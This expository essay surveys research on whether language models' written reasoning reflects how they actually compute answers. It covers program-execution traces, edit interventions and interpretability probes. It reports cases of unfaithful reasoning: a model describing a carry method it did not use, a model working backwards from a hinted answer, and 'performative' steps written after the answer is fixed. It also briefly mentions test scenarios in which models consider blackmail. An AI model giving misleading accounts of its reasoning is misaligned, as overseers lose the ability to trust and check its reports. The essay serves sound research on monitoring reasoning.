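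### A loop with one wrong update

This short program doubles a number twice:

```
def f(x):
    n = 2
    while n > 0:
        n -= 1
        x *= 2
    return x
```

Suppose a model simulates f(6) and makes one mistake.

| Step | Line that runs | Interpreter's record | Model's trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n = 2 | x = 6, n = 2 | x = 6, n = 2 |
| 2 | while n > 0 | x = 6, n = 2 | x = 6, n = 2 |
| 3 | n -= 1 | x = 6, n = 1 | x = 6, n = 1 |
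| 4 | x *= 2 | x = 12, n = 1 | **x = 8**, n = 1 |
| 5 | while n > 0 | x = 12, n = 1 | x = 8, n = 1 |
| 6 | n -= 1 | x = 12, n = 0 | x = 8, n = 0 |
| 7 | x *= 2 | x = 24, n = 0 | x = 16, n = 0 |
| 8 | while n > 0 | x = 24, n = 0 | x = 16, n = 0 |
| 9 | return x | 24 | 16 |

The trace first diverges from the reference at step 4, where the model added 2 instead of doubling. The later steps only carry this error forward. The model lists the right lines in the right order, so a checker that compared only the lines would pass this trace.

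A mistake in n has a different effect. If the model forgets to subtract 1 from n at step 3, it runs the loop three times and returns 48. Its lines also stop matching the interpreter's from step 9 onwards.

### Training on the interpreter's record

In 2021, Nye and colleagues used records like this as training data. They trained a model of about 137 billion parameters to write each line of a program in the order it would run, followed by the values of the local variables. A trace counted as exact only if every state and the full sequence of lines matched the interpreter's. Because an exact trace includes the right output, subtracting the rate of exact traces from the rate of right outputs shows how often the model gave the right output with an inexact trace.

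| Training data | Right outputs | Exact traces | Right outputs with an inexact trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 374 programming tasks | 24.6% | 6.7% | 73% |
| 17,000 programs that a model wrote for those tasks | 35.5% | 26.8% | 25% |
| The same, plus competition programs and single lines of code | 46.0% | 41.9% | 9% |

With the smallest training set, writing a trace barely improved on the 22.0% scored by a model trained to give the output directly. As the training set grew, correct outputs and exact traces increasingly occurred together. The extra programs did not simply make outputs easier to guess, since the direct model's score fell to 12.3% when it trained on the 17,000 programs. These results are consistent with the trace-writing model having begun to rely on its trace, although only an intervention could confirm this.

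These conditions were easy because Nye and colleagues scored only the 212 of 500 test tasks whose traces fitted within 512 tokens. In another experiment, the last line had to assign the result to a variable called "output", but a model given only three examples kept using the name v0. It scored close to zero under this rule and 26.5% when the researchers also accepted v0.

### Where reasoning models go wrong

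Models had become far more accurate by 2025. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* tested DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet on 427 Python programs. Each program had five ordinary inputs, five edge cases such as empty strings or extreme values, and two invalid inputs that should cause an error. Success rates ranged from about 85% to 98%.

The prompt told each model to write out how it derived the output. Three researchers marked the first error in each failed trace and independently labelled why the reasoning failed, and three others reviewed the labels. Because the researchers read only failed traces, the study can't show how often a right output followed a wrong step. They also assumed, without testing it, that the outputs came from the traces.

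They sorted the errors into nine categories. The table adds up their counts for ordinary and edge-case inputs, which come to 1,400.

| Category | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 670 | Working out 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 |
| Indexing | 127 | Counting from −11 up to −1 in a loop that never runs |
| Misreported output | 116 | Reaching "aaayyyaba" but answering "aaayyyaab" |
| Skipped statements | 113 | Leaving out updates inside a loop |
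| Unchecked facts or logic | 99 | Treating 2,639 as prime, although it is 7 × 13 × 29 |
| Misread input | 97 | Getting the length of the input wrong |
| Control flow | 89 | Judging two different characters to be equal |
| Built-in functions | 55 | Giving the wrong result for a cryptographic hash |
| Hallucination | 34 | Reporting a time-out that did not happen |

In misreported outputs, the reverse of lucky answers, the model carried out the steps correctly but then gave an answer that didn't match them.

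About half the failures began at a basic statement, such as an assignment or an arithmetic update, and about a tenth at a print statement. Programs contain many assignments, and the study doesn't report how often each kind of statement ran, so an assignment isn't necessarily more likely to cause a failure than a loop condition.

The researchers then tried to repair 439 of the computation errors with a tool. For each one, a person found the faulty calculation, wrote it correctly in Python and ran it. The model then continued from the correct part of its trace and the computed result. This fixed 258 answers, which the paper reports as 58%. In the other cases, the model failed to use the result properly, had also made a different kind of mistake, or introduced a new one.

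The experiment shows that many failures depended on a single calculation. It is weaker evidence of how well a model would do with its own calculator, because a person had already found the error and decided what to compute. The researchers also didn't test how many answers the models would have corrected just by trying again.

### Understanding a program and running it

A model might fail because it misunderstands the program or because it understands the program but can't simulate it. In *CodeReasoner*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2025) examined 50 failures by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRUXEval, a collection of short Python functions. The model usually described the function before simulating it, and in 47 of the 50 cases the error came in the simulation.

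In one of these, a loop replaces letters in a string for as long as the string contains "a" or "A". The replacements are a to i, i to o, o to u and e to a. The model described all this correctly, but when given the string "biec", it wrote that "a" was present, entered the loop and answered "boic". The loop should never have run, so the right answer is "biec". The model also made the replacements incorrectly, because one round would turn "biec" into "boac".

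This is a small sample from one small model, and a correct description in words can hide a misunderstanding of some detail. But a different kind of experiment also points to execution as the main difficulty. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of solving 40 kinds of algorithmic task. When a model wrote a program and a computer ran it, accuracy was 31.6 percentage points higher than when the model reasoned in prose. When the model wrote the program and simulated it itself, accuracy was only 0.15 points higher than with prose.

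### Right outputs without the right values

A model that gets a program's output by simulating the program should also be able to predict the intermediate steps. *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests this with four questions about the same run: whether a given statement runs, what value and type a variable has afterwards, which statement comes next, and what the program outputs. The 15 models tested, all from 2023 or early 2024, correctly predicted 61.8% of outputs on average, but only 35.6% of variable states and 19.4% of next statements.

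Chen and colleagues also combined the four answers into a consistency score. They assumed that each question requires the knowledge needed for the earlier ones, so a model that misses one question should not get a later one right. Four right answers earn 1 point, or 1/2 if only the last is wrong, 1/4 if the last two are wrong and 1/8 if only the first is right. Any other pattern earns 0. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average was 10.3, and the best model, GPT-4-Turbo, scored 42.5.

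Four wrong answers are consistent with one another but also earn zero, so these low scores don't mean that the models contradicted themselves in most cases. The questions also don't strictly depend on the ones before them, since a model can know that a loop will continue without knowing whether the counter is 5 or 6.

*CoRE* (Gao, Peng et al., 2026) found a similar gap in a stronger model. Its benchmark has 255 programs that solve 60 problems in different ways, with questions about values in the middle of a run. With a plain prompt, GPT-5 predicted the output correctly for every version of the program and every test input on 84.6% of the problems, but it correctly answered only 19.0% of the questions about intermediate values. The paper calls this "superficial execution".

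However, GPT-5 answered 64.9% of the same questions correctly when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so it could work out many of the values it had got wrong. The questions may also have been harder than predicting the output, because the language models that wrote them were told to combine several difficulties, such as values that build up inside nested branches.

In both studies, the models answered the questions about intermediate values separately from the question about the output. Unlike the figures from Nye and colleagues, the results therefore don't show what share of right outputs followed a wrong written step. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) compares the two kinds of question on 400 cases and warns against treating gaps between the two results as proof of a particular internal failure.

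In *The Path Not Taken*, Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues (2026) ask a model which lines of a program run for a given input, and then ask it to change the input so that the program takes a branch it had missed. The second task can have many right answers, and running the program shows whether the model's input is correct. In tests of 13 models on 445 pairs of these tasks, strong performance on one task did not guarantee success on both together.

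### What a prose version loses

An interpreter's record of a program's execution is precise, but it is long and doesn't resemble the reasoning that language models usually write. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model rewrite such records as prose explanations. They kept an explanation only if it ended with the correct output. This left about 80 million explanations of ordinary functions and 115,000 of competition programs.

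A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these explanations correctly predicted 75.5% of outputs on CRUXEval, compared with 48.5% for one trained without them. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended only on the predicted output. They also trained a larger model, CWM, to revise its own programs after seeing how they ran. CWM solved 65.3% of one set of competition problems when an interpreter ran the programs and 63.2% when it simulated the runs itself. A version trained only to write solutions solved 60.8%.

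But the filter checked only the last line of each explanation. One published example describes a function that finds the largest sum of neighbouring numbers in a list. For the list 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, the running total stays at 1 throughout. The explanation covers the first two rounds of the loop separately and the remaining three together. The combined part includes the false statement that an earlier step had updated the total by "incrementally adding 1". The explanation still passed because its final answer, 1, is right.

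Maimon and colleagues see the freedom to summarise as an advantage because one sentence can replace many nearly identical steps. But summarising also removes the states a checker would need to find where an error began. The researchers had the original records, so they could have checked every value stated in the prose against them. They measured success by the models' outputs, so the gains don't show that the written simulations became more accurate line by line.

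Some prose is too vague for a checker to test. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example "the list should be sorted before merging". A person can understand this, but a checker can't test it until someone specifies which list, at which line and in what order. The paper recommends writing such claims as assertions, which are conditions that the interpreter evaluates when it reaches them.

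### Questions about whole repositories

In real software, a single run passes through many functions and files. *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) evaluates models on 480 questions about 12 large Python projects, with answers taken from recorded test runs. In a typical case, the test made about 600 function calls and ran nearly 4,000 lines of code. The models could search and read the code but not run it.

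GPT-5.4, the best of the five models tested, answered 37.7% of the questions correctly. It did well on properties that hold in every run (81%), such as whether a date always has eight characters, and on the path through a single function (70%). For runs of a single test, it correctly answered 48% of questions about variable values and object states. It correctly answered only 7% of dataflow questions, which require identifying the assignment that supplied each value the program later used.

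The scoring explains part of this range. An answer had to match the record exactly, so one missing pair makes a dataflow answer wrong, even if it lists dozens of pairs. A question about a general property may need only "true" or "false". Still, when the researchers read GPT-5.4's 299 wrong answers, they classed only 5% as near misses and 2% as formatting problems. In one case the record contained 44 pairs and the model listed 260, many of them from functions other than the one in the question.

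GPT-5.4 also made the kind of mistake shown in the doubling example. It sometimes correctly identified which lines of a loop ran but gave a variable's value from an earlier iteration.

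## Editing a written step to see whether the model uses it

A model's simulation of a program can match the interpreter at every line even if the model got the output some other way. Researchers can test for this with an intervention, in which they change a written value and let the model continue.

Suppose a researcher changes the first remainder in the correct Euclid trace from 42 to 40. The researcher also has to delete the later lines, because they still contain the old numbers and the model could continue from those. The model now sees only the question and "252 mod 105 = 40".

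| What the model writes next | Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 105 mod 40 = 25, then remainders of 15, 10, 5 and 0 | 5 | It used the edited 40 |
| 105 mod 42 = 21, then a remainder of 0 | 21 | It got 42 from somewhere other than the written line |
| A remark that the remainder should be 42, then the correct lines | 21 | It read the line, checked it and rejected it |
| 105 mod 40 = 25, then remainders of 15, 10, 5 and 0 | 21 | It did not take its answer from its last lines |

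Three of the four rows end in 21, so researchers have to read the continuation as well as the answer.

### Edits to multiplication and grid problems

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, ran this test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on two tasks. One was long multiplication, with a line for each pair of digits. In the other, the model had to find the largest total it could collect on a path through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down. The reference algorithm for the grid is dynamic programming, which finds the best total for each cell by adding the cell's own number to the larger of the totals above it and to its left.

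The model was almost always right with a trace, but without one it began to struggle when both numbers had three digits and failed completely on larger ones. Accuracy barely changed when the researchers removed words such as "digit" and "carry" from the multiplication traces and trained on the remaining numbers and symbols.

The numbers didn't have to be text either. The researchers replaced written results with special tokens that each held a number as a vector. The vector had ten positions per digit, with a 1 marking the digit's value. For example, 42 has a 1 in position 2 for its units, a 1 in position 14 for its tens, and zeros elsewhere. The model multiplied about as accurately as before, but its accuracy on 4-by-5 grids fell by 9%. When the researchers also left out some of the totals, so that the model had to do up to three comparisons and additions between one token and the next,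 the model got nearly all the larger totals wrong.

For the edits, Zhu and colleagues used pairs of four-digit numbers and 4-by-4 grids. They changed one number in each trace but kept its number of digits and, if it had several, its first digit. In 8493 × 7, for example, the first step is 3 × 7 = 21, which gives a carry of 2. Changing the carry to 4 makes the next step 9 × 7 + 4 = 67 instead of 65. The model then wrote 59471 instead of 59451, which matches the algorithm's result with the changed carry.

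The model reached the predicted result after 7,383 of 9,999 multiplication edits, or 73.8%. The success rate on grids was significantly higher. The 2,616 multiplication failures were of five types:

| Failure | Cases | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 1,291 | The model skipped the written digits in an easy multiplication, usually by 0 or 1 |
| Addition | 767 | It added the partial results incorrectly |
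| Reconstruction | 496 | A partial result did not match the digits written for it |
| Miscellaneous | 56 | Other errors |
| Copying | 6 | A partial result did not appear correctly in the addition |

When the researchers changed a carry in 7967 × 1000 from 0 to 9, the model adjusted the next digit but left the result of the multiplication unchanged. It apparently used a shortcut, copying any number multiplied by 1. A checker would have passed every digit line in the unedited trace, including lines that didn't affect the result. A model can therefore use only some of the lines in a valid trace.

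The 73.8% is only a rough guide to how often the model used the edited value. A model can use an edited digit and then add incorrectly, which counts as a failure. Some edits were easy to pass because they changed the final result in the trace, which the model only had to copy.

Some grid edits also can't show whether the model used the edited value. In a grid with 15 and 5 in the top row and 41 and 61 in the bottom row, the totals are 15 and 20, then 56 and 117. Changing the 20 to 25 leaves the last total at 117, because the path through 56 still gives the higher total. A model that ignored this edit would still be counted as a success. Zhu and colleagues chose the totals at random, so edits like this may account for part of the higher success rate.

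This model was also unusually likely to follow an edit, because it couldn't do the larger multiplications without a trace and its training traces followed a fixed algorithm with no examples of correcting a mistake. General-purpose models often differ in both respects.

### Tests from 2023

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed the traces a 175-billion-parameter assistant wrote for eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the trace short after each sentence, had another model put a mistake into one sentence, or had a model reword the beginning. After a mistake or a rewording, the assistant regenerated the rest of the trace.

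Reliance on the trace varied widely by task. The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. The tasks ranked in almost the same order when mistakes were inserted into the trace.

These tests recorded only whether the answer changed, not whether it changed to a predicted value. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. When the 24% was changed to 20%, the assistant correctly calculated 6% from it, found that 6% was not an option, and chose 4.67%. The continuation shows that it used the false number. But the answer could also have changed if a strange sentence had confused the assistant, and the score would have been the same.

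On seven of the eight sets, writing a trace changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's. In a separate test on addition, the trace also mattered less for larger models and for easier sums. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies less on its trace when it can answer without one.

Rewording the written steps had almost no effect on accuracy in 2023, which was evidence against models hiding information in their choice of words. But in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the traces of nine newer open reasoning models on problems that all nine could solve, and rewording lowered accuracy more consistently than false facts or random characters did.

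About 7% of sentences in the reworded traces expressed doubt, compared with about 15% in ordinary traces. The models continued in the same confident style, and when the rewording came early, several of them wrote traces about 60% shorter. Wording can therefore affect the answer by changing how much the model checks its work, even if the wording doesn't contain a code.

### Larger models and edited program traces

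*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) applied the exact form of the test to twelve open models with built-in reasoning turned off. In one of the four tasks, the model traced a short Python function and gave its output. The researchers then changed a variable's value in the trace, computed the output this implied, and asked the model for the output again. If the model's own trace was wrong, they replaced it with a correct one.

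| Model | Output agreed with its own trace | Output agreed with the edited trace | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 26% | 26% | 13% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 55% | 35% | 30% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 66% | 27% | 24% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 74% | 17% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 60% | 47% | 43% |

The largest Qwen model's answers matched its trace most often before the edit but followed the edited trace least often. A match between a trace and an answer is therefore poor evidence that the answer came from the trace. Somov and colleagues conclude that the more capable models compute the output directly from the function.

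The function was still in the prompt, however, and the edited trace usually contradicted it. The test counted the function's true output as a failure, even though it correctly answered the original question. Telling the models to trust the trace over everything else hardly helped. On the program task, the share in the last column stayed at 30% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and rose from 22% to 25% for a Llama model of the same size. Training the models to follow edits raised the share to 37% for Qwen and 34% for Llama.

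Letting a tool work out the answer from the trace had a much larger effect. The models only had to pass the edited trace to the tool, and in most cases the gap between agreement before and after the edit almost disappeared. This shows that the models could read and copy the edited trace, but not that they would have used it to work out the answer themselves.

Across the four tasks, models usually followed an inserted mistake more often than they followed a correction to a faulty trace. So correcting a step may not improve the model's answer.

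### When the model corrects the edit

Reasoning models often object to an edited step. When von Recum and colleagues inserted a false mathematical fact, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem. Expressions of doubt rose sharply after most kinds of edit and returned to their usual level within about five sentences. The models usually still reached the right answer. When a model objects to an edit and its answer doesn't change, this shows that it read the step and rejected it.

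In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) inserted misleading steps into reasoning traces for multiple-choice questions, for instance by moving each option to a different letter. Another model then judged whether the continuation openly corrected the step or followed it. A trace counted as faithful if the tested model corrected the step and kept its conclusion, or followed the step and changed its conclusion to match. On graduate-level science questions, the average faithfulness scores of six open models ranged from 46% to 58%.

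The phrasing of the inserted step also affected the score. QwQ-32B scored 40% when the changed letters appeared in an ordinary step and 69% when the same change was phrased as a reconsideration. A single edit therefore measures the model's response to the wording as well as to the changed content.

*RFEval* (2026) similarly treats a correction as faithful if the model states it and unfaithful if the model makes it silently. But a model can also correct an error after its trace has ended. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put false sums into the thinking of four open models. In one case, the inserted sum 3 + 4 = 6 led the model to conclude its thinking with $20, but it still gave the correct final answer, $18.

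On grade-school problems, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 often gave a right answer after thinking that ended in a wrong one. These silent recoveries made up 55–78% of their outputs, and open corrections made up less than 6%. Qwen3-4B recovered openly in 42.7% of cases and silently in 20.1%.

The models might have ignored the trace and solved the problem again in the answer. To test this, Phan and colleagues hid the question, so the numbers could only come from the trace, and the pattern persisted. However, the trace still contained "3 + 4", so a model could have taken those numbers from the faulty line and redone the sum without using the line's result.

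Without inserted errors, the models gave a right answer after wrong reasoning in at most 1.9% of cases. GPT-5 wrote the inserted false steps, so the models may have been responding partly to the unfamiliar text.

### How important a step looks and how much it matters

Researchers can also measure a step's effect without writing any text of their own. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had the model continue 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it. They call the difference in how often it reaches its original answer the step's advantage:

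advantage = P(same answer, continuing after the step) − P(same answer, continuing before the step)

In one geometry trace, the model wrote two sentences about a possible mistake, first in the problem set-up and later in the coordinates of a point. The first sentence had no effect, although it looks as important to a reader as the second. The second led the model to find a sign error and raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to about 94%.

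Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it very likely changed this probability by more than 10 percentage points. In traces that a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote for mathematics problems, about 2% of steps were consequential. The researchers then had other models judge from the text which steps these were, and graded them with a score on which random guessing gets about 0.02. Because each probability is estimated from 50 samples, even a perfect judge would score only about 0.5 to 0.6.

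Judges with no special training for this task did poorly, and the best scored about a ninth of the maximum on familiar kinds of problem. On those problems, trained judges scored 0.28–0.30 when the trace ended in a wrong answer, but only 0.065–0.10 when it ended in a right one. Untrained judges improved with size, and the largest judge had 32 billion parameters, so stronger ones may do better.

Advantage and the edit test measure different things. Suppose a model always gets 252 mod 105 right. It will reach 21 whether it continues from before or after that line, so the line's advantage is zero. But changing the line's result from 42 to 40 could make the model answer 5. Du and colleagues make the same point about logical expressions, where a necessary step can have zero advantage. The judges' low scores therefore show that they can't tell where the outcome was decided, but they may still be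 able to tell which lines the answer depends on.

### Why an edit can mislead

A model may treat an edited step differently from one it wrote itself. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in scenarios where a model considers blackmail. Sentences meant to discourage the blackmail had little effect when they were written by hand or taken from other traces. The effect was much larger when the researchers sampled the model until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning itself, and some of these sentences stopped the blackmail entirely.

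The difference may be smaller in arithmetic, where an edit needs to change only one digit. For Euclid's algorithm, the equivalent would be to sample the first line repeatedly until the model itself writes a wrong remainder, which could take a very long time if the model rarely makes mistakes.

Another way to avoid unusual text is to leave the trace unchanged but block the model's attention to part of it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) did this with three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, saved after successive stages of training, as they added numbers of up to six digits. Blocking attention to statements that applied a carry disturbed the later text more in the second and third versions than in the first. But only the third version's traces made answers more accurate, whichever version read them. A model can therefore become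 more sensitive to a step without answering more accurately.

An edit can also miss real use when the model has another way to get the same value. A model may normally take 42 from the trace, but recompute it from the question when it sees 40. It would then still answer 21, even though it relied on the written line in the unedited run. Macar and colleagues found that models often restate an idea after it is removed, so the researchers resampled until it stayed out of the trace. Statements of a plan were hard to remove, but removing them had large effects. The million-move Tower of Hanoi experiment avoided this redundancy because each request contained only the latest position.

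Sometimes an edit has no effect because the model can't retrieve the value. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model two labelled words separated by 1,024 tokens of filler and asked for the first word. It was wrong in all 400 cases. When they repeated the correct label and word every 128 tokens, it was right in 399. If a model ignores an edit made far back in a long trace, it may have failed to retrieve the value rather than taken a shortcut.

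An edit can change the answer even if the model interprets the step differently from a reader. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes written reasoning as stored computational state, which the model may encode in its own way. In the private code for the five balls, where B stands for A, changing a letter would change the answer, but not to the one a reader would expect. Testing whether the model gives the exact result predicted is therefore more informative than testing whether its answer changes. If a model continues from 40 with remainders of 25, 15, 10, 5 and 0, it is treating "40" as the number forty.

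That evidence applies only to the number, not the words around it. The multiplication model did just as well without the word "carry", so its response to an edited carry doesn't show that it used the word. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) also reports Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that faithfulness tests of this kind measure the consistency of a model's outputs, not its internal workings.

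## Comparing written steps with the model's internal activity

When editing a trace can't distinguish two networks, researchers can measure their activations, the numbers each layer produces as it processes a token. One way to read them is with a probe, as in the experiments on iGSM networks.

An attribution graph maps the internal features that drove one output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues build these graphs in *Circuit Tracing* by replacing part of the network with a more interpretable component that imitates it. The component's units, called features, often correspond to something a person can name, such as "the sum ends in 5". The graph shows which features strengthened or weakened which others. Because the graph describes the modified network, researchers test it by suppressing or swapping features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

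### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. When Haiku answers 36 + 59, two paths run in parallel:

- The approximate path combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and gives a sum near 92.
- The last-digit path combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and gives a sum ending in 5.

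Together, the two parallel paths lead to 95. But when the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens to get 9. The graph for the answer in that conversation again showed the two parallel paths. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a different process.

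A checker would pass every line of Haiku's explanation, but the explanation misdescribes how Haiku computed the answer. Haiku wrote it after the answer, so it isn't a trace. Barez and colleagues list this example among the failures of chain-of-thought reasoning, but it doesn't show what would have happened if Haiku had written the carry before the answer. Those digits would then have been in its input, and it might have used them.

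In another of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, which Barez and colleagues also describe, the model did write steps before its answer. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote that a cosine was 0.8 and continued from there to 4. The attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because it would lead to the hinted answer. A checker could test whether the cosine was right but could not determine how the model got it.

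Haiku can also compute an intermediate result without writing it. For (4 + 5) * 3, features for 4 + 5 promote the output "9", but other features indicate that a multiplication follows, and the model uses the 9 to reach 27. Researchers can test such a path by swapping a feature, just as they can test a trace by editing a number. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku used its "6 + 9" feature to predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does.

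Other models may add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and proposes that they add by rotating these points, as on a clock. For example, moving 9 places forward from 6 on a dial with ten positions leads to 5, the last digit of 36 + 59.

These case studies show that mismatches exist, but they don't establish how common they are. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from that quarter.

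### The moment a model settles on an answer

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (May 2026), Li, Yang and colleagues measured mismatches on a larger scale, testing nine open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of problems. After each written step, they used the logit lens, which turns an intermediate layer's activations into a prediction of the next token, as if that layer were the last. They treated the model as committed when the lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3, and the trace as having reached the answer once the correct answer had appeared anywhere in the text.

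These two indicators agreed on 61.9% of steps. Averaging the published results over the nine models shows how much this depends on the task:

| Task | Steps on which the indicators agreed |
|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 78% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 75% |
| Logical deduction | 72% |
| Simple formal logic (PrOntoQA) | 68% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 61% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 52% |
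| Planning a route through a graph (ProsQA) | 27% |

The general-knowledge average combines two very different groups of scores. Four models scored about 90%, and the other five scored about 25% or less. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models scored 90%, but the 14-billion-parameter model scored 19%. Real differences in the timing of the models' thinking are unlikely to follow that pattern, so the measure may be capturing something else, such as how each model formats its answers.

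In one example, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was asked which of five runners had the highest average speed. After the first step, the lens already gave the correct answer, Evelyn, a probability of 0.97. The model then wrote ten more steps to work out the speeds. All the arithmetic was correct, and the probability never changed by more than 0.03 from one step to the next. A checker would have passed these steps, although they apparently did little to determine the answer.

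The opposite happened when Llama 3.1 8B answered a physics question. The lens gave the correct option a probability of at least 0.89 throughout 15 steps, but the written calculation arrived at 0.5 metres per second instead of the correct 1.58. The model then wrote that its result matched none of the options.

The lens can also miss what a model has worked out. In one mathematics problem, the model derived a lower bound of 16 at step 2, but the lens gave the answer 16 a probability of zero. The probability was 1 at step 3, where the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16". Li and colleagues acknowledge that the lens may detect when the model is about to write the answer rather than when it has solved the problem.

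### What the "confabulated" steps show

Li and colleagues sorted 168,302 mismatches into five overlapping types. The largest type, "confabulated steps", made up 58.0% of the mismatches. They interpret these steps as reasoning that continues after the model has settled on its answer. But a mismatch counts as this type whenever the answer's probability changes by less than 0.02 from one step to the next, even if the probability stays low.

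The text can also be ahead of the lens, as in the problem about the lower bound. An estimated 85% of confabulated steps came from responses in which the lens did not reach the answer at least two steps before the text did. A design feature of Gemma 3 27B compresses its output probabilities, and all 5,880 of the model's mismatches counted as confabulated. The 58.0% figure therefore doesn't measure how often models keep reasoning after they have decided.

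Li and colleagues also examined 314 responses with 1,704 such steps, where the answer's probability did stay above the threshold. The model's preferred answer never changed during these steps, which they treat as evidence that the steps were empty and not a form of checking. But they had selected steps at which the probability barely moved, so a change of answer was very unlikely.

Their tests of the text itself provide better evidence. Replacing the text of steps that only the confabulation detector had flagged changed accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps hurt accuracy more. This suggests that the models didn't need most of the flagged steps, whatever the reason for the flat probability.

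### Traces that continue after the answer is fixed

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions. At points throughout each trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

- A probe read the model's activations up to that point.
- The researchers cut the trace short and made the model answer immediately.
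- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer or replied that the text did not yet indicate one.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, and the reader caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the rates at which the probe and the reader improved was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so a considerable gap remained on the harder questions.

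In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to explain the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence in the final answer was above 90% from the beginning, but the model still wrote that it needed to "recall" the term and went through all four options three times. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout.

Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. But a delay between the probe and the reader doesn't always mean the trace is misleading. A person who already knows the answer may still write the argument before the conclusion, and the reader was told to wait until the text indicated an answer. The trace is misleading when it presents the question as open, as the "New World Order" trace did.

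Some signs of doubt (reconsiderations, sudden realisations and returns to earlier steps) were about twice as common per step in the responses without this constant high confidence. The researchers found no consistent pattern in whether these passages came before or after a change in the probe's prediction, so a written "wait" does not reliably show when the model's internal answer changed.

A trace may also contain steps that help the model reach its answer, followed by steps that don't. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured the probability of each answer at the end of every step. Typically the model moved through temporary guesses and then, often in a single step, settled on a stable answer well before the reasoning ended. Stopping at that point shortened traces by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance. This suggests that the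 later steps were mostly unnecessary, but the model may have needed the earlier ones to reach its answer.

### Early guesses and unused information

A model that settles on an answer early may still be checking it. In another of Boppana and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 had to predict the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe's confidence in one option rose to 90% while the model was applying the rules of Python 2. At step 38, the model considered how the two versions differ, and both the trace and the probe's prediction changed. Someone who stopped reading the trace when the probe reached 90% would have missed the correction.

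Suppose a model's first guess is right 97% of the time, and the model then checks every guess properly. Checking will change its answer in only 3 cases out of 100. In the other 97, the answer's probability may stay flat, just as it would if the later steps had no purpose. The example of the runners therefore can't show by itself whether the model used the ten calculations to check its guess or wrote them only for show. Telling these apart requires cases where the first guess is wrong, because a proper check would change the answer only in those cases.

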